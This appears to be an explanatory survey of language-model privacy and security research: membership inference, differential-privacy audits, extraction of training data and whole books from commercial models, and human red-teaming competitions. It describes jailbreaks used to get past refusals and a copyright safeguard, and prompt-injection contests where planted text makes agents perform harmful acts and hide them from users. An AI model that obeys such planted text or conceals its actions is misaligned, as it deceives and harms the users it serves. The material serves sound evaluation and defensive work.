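A large Λ suggests that the text is a member of the training set. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), evaluations have overstated how well even this attack works. When developers take standard precautions against overfitting and members are a realistic minority of the texts tested, a much smaller share of the texts it labels as members are correctly labeled. Its scores are still useful for ranking texts by risk.

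### Results confounded by date

Training hundreds of large language models is too expensive for most researchers, so many tested cheaper attacks on existing models. They also needed texts from outside the training set, and often chose newer ones. The benchmark WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on such a test by recognizing recent events or changes in wording, without detecting any memorization.

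Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can far outperform published attacks on the same benchmarks. A blind method can't measure what a model has memorized, so its success shows that the members and non-members differ in some other way. Their own tests use open models with public training data and copies saved partway through training, so text from later in training can serve as non-members for an earlier copy.

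In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around OLMo 2 that matches members and non-members more closely. They matched the texts by vocabulary and total length, and by date and quality where they had the data. They also rejected a non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier given only the words of each text scored close to chance in every domain, so little difference in vocabulary remained for an attack to exploit.

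Of the 18 attacks tested, two tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was Zlib, an old and simple attack. Selecting members without this matching changed AUCs by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib by 0.31. A reader therefore can't correct an unmatched result by subtracting a fixed amount.

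The attacks also did much better on some data than their low average suggests. On three sets of specially written mathematics problems and solutions, the more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text, so the uniform format of the problem sets may be responsible.

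### What stronger attacks achieve

Weak results could mean that the attacks are poor, or that large models retain few traces of most individual texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale than before. They trained over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them in each main experiment. They randomly chose which texts each model saw, so a text's date could not reveal whether it was in the training set.

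When the models saw each text once and the amount of data matched their size, as is typical in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The model with 85 million parameters was the most vulnerable, and one of the largest, with about a billion, had an AUC of only 0.553. Repetition helped the attacker, raising the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data. These single-pass figures therefore understate the risk to a business that fine-tunes a model on a small set of emails over several passes.

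Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. Half of all candidates were in the training set, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only one candidate in 100 were in the training set and the attack separated members from non-members equally well, about 2.5% of its top choices would be members.

None of the 713 was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore succeed on text that an attacker couldn't practically extract, so a tester can't substitute one attack for the other. However, these models are small by current standards, and larger models memorize more.

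### The limit set by differential privacy

The attacks so far measure leakage after training. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one training example can affect the result. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one example, and M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes S,

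P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Let S be all the trained models for which an attacker would say "this email was in the training set". The left side is then the true-positive rate and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate, which gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The bound holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the agency trains with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of members. The table gives the highest possible true-positive rate for other cases with the same δ.

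| False-positive rate | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 54.6% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 5.5% | no limit |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.55% | 29.8% |

The usual method for training with differential privacy, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can change the weights in a training step and adds random noise. More noise lowers ε but makes the model less accurate, so developers often accept a fairly large ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the guarantee at ε = 8 as doubtful in the worst case, since e^8 is about 3,000. The actual leakage may be smaller than the proof allows.

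The guarantee also covers one example at a time. If a customer's booking number appears in five emails and each email counts as an example, the bound for the booking number uses 5ε, and δ grows as well. With ε = 1 per email, the factor rises from e¹ ≈ 2.7 to e⁵ ≈ 148.

### Audits with canaries

An audit uses the bound in reverse. If an attack on a canary achieves certain error rates, the true ε must be at least

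ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used a membership inference attack to check a published training method for image classifiers with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. The attack classified that image as part of a model's training set if the model's loss on it was below a fixed threshold. It did so for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

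At that false-positive rate of 0.174%, the claimed ε would have allowed a true-positive rate of at most about 0.22%, but the attack achieved 4.922%. These rates give an ε of about 3.3, though some of that could be chance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used a lower confidence limit of 4.491% for the true-positive rate and an upper limit of 0.274% for the false-positive rate, which still gave ε > 2.79. They traced the problem to a programming error that made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size, here 4,096. About 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim.

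An audit can only show that ε is at least some value, so passing this one would not have confirmed the claim. The guarantee covers every possible example, and another image might have leaked more. To get a tighter bound from each test, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the bound to the attacker's "not a member" answers, replacing the two rates above with the correct and wrong "not a member" rates, and takes the higher of the two results.

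Training even 1,000 language models for an audit is rarely affordable. A cheaper method plants many canaries in a single run, including each one with probability 1/2, and then has the attacker guess which were included. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the trade-off: the method is practical for larger models but can give a looser bound. If δ is zero, the chance of a given number of correct guesses can't exceed what independent guesses would achieve if each were right with probability

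e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 4, the privacy guarantee allows each guess to be correct with a probability of up to 98.2%, so even a perfect score may be weak evidence of a violation. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports an audit of a private algorithm with 200 canaries and 100 guesses. The researchers removed all the noise, which destroys the privacy guarantee, and the attacker guessed correctly every time. The audit still failed to detect a violation, because an algorithm that met the guarantee could have produced the same score with a probability of up to 16.8%. Ignoring δ, bringing that probability below 5% would take about 165 correct guesses in a row. The paper recommends 2,000 canaries or more.

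An attacker can also decline to guess when unsure about a canary. According to the description of *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for such audits, this can strengthen the bound, but too many abstentions leave too few guesses for a precise estimate.

If the agency considered its fine-tuned model too risky to share, it might use the model to write synthetic emails and share only those. Searching these emails for copies of the canaries could miss a leak, because a canary can slightly change the wording of the whole collection without appearing in any one email. Mitchell and colleagues therefore train a second model on the synthetic text and check whether it assigns higher probability to the inserted canaries than to the held-out ones. This test detected leaks more reliably than an earlier method that counted pairs of adjacent tokens.

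## Extraction from commercial models with undisclosed training data

Suppose the travel agency's assistant, which runs on a commercial model, answers a customer with a paragraph that also appears in a published guidebook. The developer doesn't disclose the model's training data, so the agency can't check whether it includes the paragraph. The model may have memorized the paragraph, but the customer may also have pasted it into the conversation, or the assistant may have copied it from a web page it had just opened. The paragraph may also consist of stock phrases that any good model could produce.

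A tester can rule out copying by using the model without a search tool and checking that the prompt doesn't contain the text. To rule out a lucky guess, the tester has to compare the output with a large collection of public text or a copy of one particular work, and find a match too long to be a coincidence.

### Matching output against public text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, combined four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte corpus and searched it for text ChatGPT produced. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared verbatim in the corpus. They chose this length after checking news articles written after one of the datasets was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure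 to be safe.

Ordinary prompts recovered almost no training data from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model the researchers tested. Only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a match, compared with about 0.85% for a related model not trained for conversation. The researchers then found an unusual type of prompt that made the chat model drop its conversational style and produce text like that in its training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

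Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported a count of 27,171 for the same $200 in the published version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They also recovered 23 passages from Gemini 1.5 Pro for $113. In another attack, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train ChatGPT to continue texts, after which more than 23% of attempts produced training data.

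The corpus search missed many matches. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 that contained text from the web, while the corpus search had found only 70. An output that doesn't match the corpus may therefore still be memorized.

Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw in July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. According to the 2025 version, a patch had stopped the original attack. The fine-tuning attack seemed harder to prevent without major changes to the service.

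### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, in two phases.

In the first phase, the researchers gave the model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the model refused, they could use a jailbreak that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of the request. They went on to the second phase only if the reply scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the book's next lines, where 1 is a complete match. In that phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, its output marked the end of the book, or the query budget ran out.

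The result could be a text as long as a novel, with small errors throughout. A test for exact matches would reject most of it, while counting every shared phrase would include coincidences. Ahmed and colleagues therefore defined near-verbatim recall, which a program calculates as follows:

- It finds stretches of words that are identical in the output and the book and come in the same order.
- It joins neighbouring stretches separated by at most two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
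- It joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.

The gaps also have to be of similar length in both texts. If m is the number of matching words left, not counting the gaps, and |B| is the number of words in the book, then

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Suppose the travel agency has published a 10,000-word guide to rail holidays and tests whether a model has memorized it. The output matches the guide for 70 words, gets one word wrong and matches for another 50. Several pages later, it matches for 60 words. The program joins the 70 and the 50 into a block of 120 matching words and discards the 60, so recall is 1.2%. The discarded stretch is longer than the 38 words that Nasr and colleagues required, so it was probably memorized too. Discarding shorter matches helps exclude those that occur by chance, but it also leaves out some memorized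 text.

As a further check, Ahmed and colleagues ran the same first phase on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the developers had trained all four models. No model got past that phase, as expected for a book that none of them could have memorized, though one book is a small control.

The table gives near-verbatim recall in per cent for ten of the 13 books. A dash means that the first phase failed.

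| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 4.0 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
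| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |

For the first row, the paper's detailed word counts give slightly lower figures, such as 92.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model also reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*. None of the four models passed the first phase with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of the first *Harry Potter* book extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700. The second phase for the first *Harry Potter* book cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $8.16 with Grok 3 and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

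The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the single run that extracted the most text. They also warn against such comparisons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed the jailbreak, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without it. GPT-4.1 was usually harder to jailbreak than Claude. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best first-phase result came after 5,179 attempts with GPT-4.1 and 258 with Claude, though for *The Hobbit* it took 24 and 23. As a safeguard, Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and the researchers changed the settings and the wording of the request to avoid this. Newer models have superseded all four, so the results may not apply to current products.

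### What a failed extraction means

GPT-4.1 always refused to continue at some point, typically at the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. They also got the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from ChatGPT's website, which they couldn't do reliably through the API. GPT-4.1's low scores therefore partly reflect its refusals and how hard the researchers tried.

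In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that a model can fail an extraction test on text it has memorized. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and prompted ChatGPT with the rest. It completed only 3.5% exactly, while the related model without conversational training completed 75%. The usual prefix test, which works well on open-weight models, would have suggested that ChatGPT had memorized almost no text.

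An attack can also be too weak to find what a model has memorized, even when nothing blocks it. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from the open model GPT-Neo 6B using random prompts, but recovered only about a third of the passages that a prefix test had already found.

A failed extraction may also mean that the model never trained on the book or didn't retain it, as with open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. The models may also have memorized passages of *The Duchess War* other than the opening, and the first phase would have missed these.

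A successful extraction shows only that the model memorized the passage it reproduced. It doesn't show which copy the developer used, because other websites may have quoted the same text.

### A dispute over short matches

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) that fine-tuning could make commercial models reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a copyrighted book. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on 81 books kept out of the fine-tuning data, using prompts that contained summaries but no passages from the books. The models produced 100 versions of every passage, and a word in the book counted as reproduced if any version contained it within a matching run of at least five words.

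In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argued in September that this measure is invalid because five words are far too few to rule out coincidence. Cooper co-authored both the ChatGPT study and the study of 13 books. Another problem is that the summaries could reveal the wording. Liu and colleagues removed matches that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, but a model can rebuild a sentence from shorter pieces.

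Suppose the agency's guide says "the night train leaves the main square at ten", and the summary mentions "a night train, which leaves from the main square around ten". A model that has never seen the guide could easily write "the night train leaves the main square". This shares at most three consecutive words with the summary, so all seven words would count as memorized.

The paper now includes the breakdown by match length that Cooper had found missing. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Counting only matches of 50 words or more would reduce average coverage to roughly 3% of a book. Most of the coverage comes from short matches, although Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that it does not come from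 short generic ones.

They also estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing each book with text the models had generated for unrelated books. The average was 11.1%, well below the main results. But this comparison doesn't address Cooper's point about the summaries, because a summary of one book contains few clues to the wording of another. Testing that point would require running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Ahmed and colleagues did this for the first phase, with one recent novel.

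The long matches are much stronger evidence of memorization. The fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in stretches of 50 words or more, and the longest stretch from any book exceeded 460 words. Cooper accepts that the long stretches are genuine extraction. Fine-tuning therefore brings out memorized text, including a great deal from a few books, but the average coverage figure greatly overstates how much of a typical book the study has shown to be memorized.

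Liu and colleagues also tried to find out where the models had encountered the books. About 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two large web corpora, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. Nearly all the books appear in known pirated collections, which makes training on full copies plausible, but most of the long passages could also have come from the web.

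### Copyright claims and privacy claims

Extraction results matter in court partly because developers have denied that their models contain copies. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". That statement is hard to reconcile with a model reproducing a passage of thousands of words almost perfectly, at least for that passage.

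The legal consequences depend on the country and on what a claimant has to prove. In November 2025, the High Court in London found no infringement in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* because the image model did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the outcome. That month, a German court ruled that OpenAI had violated copyright by using song lyrics, and OpenAI announced an appeal.

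In 2025, judges in the American cases *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* accepted that training on books could be fair use. According to Liu and colleagues, a key factor was the lack of evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books. Extraction studies might provide that evidence, but Cooper separates three questions that people often confuse: whether the weights contain a text, whether someone can extract it, and whether the extracted text could replace the original in the market.

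Near-complete extraction of *1984* is relevant to all three, although it cost over $100 and required a jailbreak. The fine-tuning study is much weaker on the third. Cooper estimates that the study's GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. Those outputs were fragments that nobody could put in order without a copy of the book. Cooper published the critique because plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in copyright litigation.

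A copyright claimant has the original and wants to know how much of it a model reproduces, but in a privacy case even one leaked telephone number can harm someone. A telephone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so a test that requires a match of that length would miss it. Nasr and colleagues instead searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for anything resembling personal data and checked whether it appeared in their corpus. They found real personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% did, so an attacker who assumed the data was real would usually have been right.

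These percentages apply to outputs produced under attack, not to ordinary conversations. The corpus consisted of public datasets, so it could confirm only data that had once been public. If the developer had obtained the old brochure with the manager's private telephone number through a private licence, the search would have classed the leaked number as invented.

The agency could check for that leak itself if it still had the brochure, but the number could still be in the weights even if the model refused to give it. The developer could search the training set for the number and test the model before adding the conversational training that hides memorized text. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing ChatGPT's original base model this way might not have been difficult, but OpenAI had not made that model public.

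## Human attackers in competitions and expert red teams

An automated attacker tends to reuse a trick that works. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how to train agents to resist planted instructions, links this habit to a surprising result, summarised by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Two automated attackers worked on the same 560 tasks and produced 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks. The researchers trained a small model on each collection, then tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks known to be weak spots. The worst of these attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other version in 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few attacks.

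People are more likely to change their approach. Someone testing the travel assistant might notice that it becomes evasive whenever the word "agency" appears, guess that a filter is looking for that word, and ask about shops that sell train tickets instead. They may also keep going for days and learn from what others have tried. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that this matters most for models that already resist the known attacks in fixed benchmarks. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST.)

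The drawback of using human attackers is that nobody can repeat the test exactly. A program can attack a later version of the assistant from the same starting point, but a person remembers what worked last time, and a new person brings different skills.

### Expert red teamers against four defences

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Most had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. The red teamers used a chat window, could not see the model's internals, and had 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A success counted only if the reviewer and GPT-4o agreed.

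The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own earlier tests.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0 | 0 |

Human attackers had success rates above 70% against LAT and CYGNET, two defences that had held each automated attack below 10%. But the automated attacks each used only one message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code was not yet available. When Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran automated Crescendo attacks against circuit breakers, the type of defence used in RR, about half succeeded. The tasks differed, but the result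 suggests that the extra turns may explain much of the gap between human and automated attacks.

The red teamers' comments are better evidence of what people contributed. RR's replies turned to gibberish when certain words came up, so some red teamers worked out which words caused this and avoided them. One red teamer had relied on one tactic against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and came up with another. Automated attacks had more success against RR than against CYGNET, but the reverse was true for people.

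Extra time did not fully make up for a lack of expertise. In a separate test on biosecurity questions, the red teamers had no technical background in the subject and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Even after Li and colleagues removed the time limit, the success rate stayed below the rates on HarmBench.

The team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material. Ha and colleagues later compressed these conversations into single prompts. Other researchers can repeat the published attacks, but the prompts are fixed, whereas a human attacker would adapt them to a new model's replies. Li and colleagues estimate that collecting the conversations cost orders of magnitude more than running an automated attack.

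### Two competitions in 2025

Public competitions attract many more attackers by offering prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes, held on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, by typing to the model or planting text in its data. Automated judges quickly decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts handled appeals. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every deployment.

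The paper also gives average success rates of 5.7% for typed attacks, 27.1% for planted ones and 12.7% overall. The 12.7% is so far above 3.4% that it must be averaged differently. The gap between typed and planted attacks does not measure the effect of the route alone, because the two kinds of attack often had different goals.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a narrower target, an email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message to an outsider. They knew how the defences worked, which made them adaptive attackers, but they could not see the assistant's replies. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

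Of about 371,000 attack emails in the first phase, the assistant's search retrieved 362,000, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. The assistant then tried to send a message in 7,200 cases, and got both the recipient and the content right in about 3,000, or 0.8% of all the attack emails. The emails that the defences flagged would have triggered the tool much more often, so attackers had to accept less effective attacks to avoid detection.

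Abdelnabi and colleagues considered 0.8% a poor measure of difficulty, because a team might submit hundreds of failed drafts before finding one that worked. They preferred the team success rate:

TSR = (teams that solved a level) / (teams that attempted it)

In one scenario, the email had to make the assistant pass on a figure from someone else's message. With GPT-4o mini as the model, 60% of teams eventually got past a text classifier, 31.8% got past a model acting as judge, and 16.6% got past all the defences combined. Across all scenarios, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge, though the numbers varied greatly between teams.

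For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o mini. But the organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the system prompt and several other things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Running a new competition for every change was not feasible.

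When the organisers replayed the collected emails unchanged against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time. Attacks in existing agent benchmarks had succeeded against the same model at most 0.2% of the time, so people had evidently found attacks that the benchmarks lacked. GPT-5.4 also wrote 500 new emails from a summary of the human techniques, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

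### Attacks that the user does not notice

The competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* required an attack both to make the agent carry out a harmful act and to keep the agent's final reply from revealing it, because a user who notices the act can try to reverse it. For example, if a planted line makes the travel assistant book an expensive suite and its reply mentions the suite, the customer can ask the agency to change the booking back. If the reply says only that the hotel will hold the room until midnight, the customer may not find out until the bill arrives.

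Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 on Gray Swan's platform. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use specialised tools, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario placed the agent in the middle of a conversation and gave the attacker one place to plant text, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. The attacker tried to make the agent do something harmful that was related to its task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

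A program checked whether the agent had carried out the act. A model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and the attack had to score at least 7 on each. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Only 32 scenarios used both judges. Seven used only the program, so they did not test concealment, and two used only the model.

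The participants made 271,588 distinct attempts. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per attempt.

Success rates were considerably lower because an attack counted only if the agent's reply also concealed the harmful act. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the act in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment condition in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, and its reply met the condition in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the act, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. An agent that sends out a password and then warns the user counts as having resisted, even though the password has leaked. The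 rates for carrying out the act, concealed or not, are therefore more relevant to operators who worry about irreversible acts.

### Rates by model and setting

Some attacks succeeded against every model. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, although it scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of scientific knowledge. Across all models, the correlation between scores on that test and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seem to affect the rate more than the model's general ability does.

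Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with specialised tools, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents. Some models were more vulnerable when operating a computer than when using specialised tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had its highest attack success rate there (16.2%), and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). The coding scenarios used real agent transcripts, which may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than the partly simulated tool scenarios did.

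Uneven attention from attackers probably doesn't explain the differences between models. The platform hid the models' names and varied their order for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to the travel agency wouldn't know what the customer had asked. The organisers also asked developers to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, which is too strong because a more skilled group might have done better under the same conditions. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

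### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. They succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

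Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on Opus exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation may be that an attack strong enough for the hardest target will usually work on easier ones. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, so they may have first developed some of the Opus attacks on other models.

Across the whole set, the attack success rate was 2.5% on Opus, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16%. This improvement appears to be real. The set included 344 attacks chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even if all of them had succeeded again, the rate on that model for the remaining attacks would still be about 37%.

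Attacks that had succeeded against a model did not always work when repeated on it. Against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The competition tried each attack only once per model, so its count of successes includes some attacks that succeeded by chance and omits some that would have worked on another try.

One template, which presents the situation to the agent as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful versions came from one participant. Dozens of successes in a competition can therefore amount to a single discovery, much as with the automated attackers in *PIPETTE*.

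### Why a 3% success rate is not a deployment's risk

The three competitions look quite different when successes are counted in another way.

| Competition | Share of attempts | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 3.4% | Attackers beat every model in every scenario |
| *LLMail-Inject*, first phase | 0.8% | 16.6% of teams beat all the defences in the data-theft scenario on GPT-4o mini |
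| Dziemian and colleagues | 3.2% | Attackers beat each model in 35% to 100% of its scenarios |

The share of attempts that succeed counts practice drafts along with finished attacks. Suppose someone writes 100 drafts before finding a line that makes the travel assistant book the suite, and that line then works four times out of five. A competition would record a 1% success rate for the search. A real attacker could search on their own account and send only the finished line to other customers' assistants, where it would succeed 80% of the time. Even an attack that often fails can succeed if repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks, the success rate against that model rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred.

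Prizes also shape what people submit. The contest with 22 models rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first, which encourages participants to reuse a working attack wherever they can. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the shortest successful text for each challenge won $200, and others could take the prize by shortening it further, so participants had a reason to keep trimming attacks that already worked. Attacks in that contest also had to leave the user's task completed, which the automated attacks in the same study did not have to do. A thief who wants customers' booking numbers has different incentives and might spend months on one agency.

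Attackers vary widely in skill. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes. The average success rate describes neither a beginner nor an expert, and it could have been quite different for the same models if a few of the experts had not taken part.

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the competition's lead organiser argues that a 0.5% rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. But the 0.5% applies only to texts written as attacks, and most of the travel agency's email is harmless. To estimate its risk, the agency would also need to know how many hostile messages arrive, how good they are and how much harm a successful one would do, none of which it can learn from a competition.

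A competition in which every attack fails does not prove that a system is secure. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to trick one person's AI assistant failed. He took this as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection was making attacks much harder, but cautioned that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

Changes in success rates between competition rounds are hard to interpret. Gray Swan had held six rounds of its injection competition by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and then opened a larger one against complete agent products. The company's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that in 2024 clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Attacking agents now takes much more technical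 expertise, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If success rates fall from one round to the next, the models may have improved, but the scenarios may also have become harder or the best attackers may have left. Replaying old attacks on the new models would help separate these explanations, but only for known attacks.

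## Case reports and field observations from deployed products

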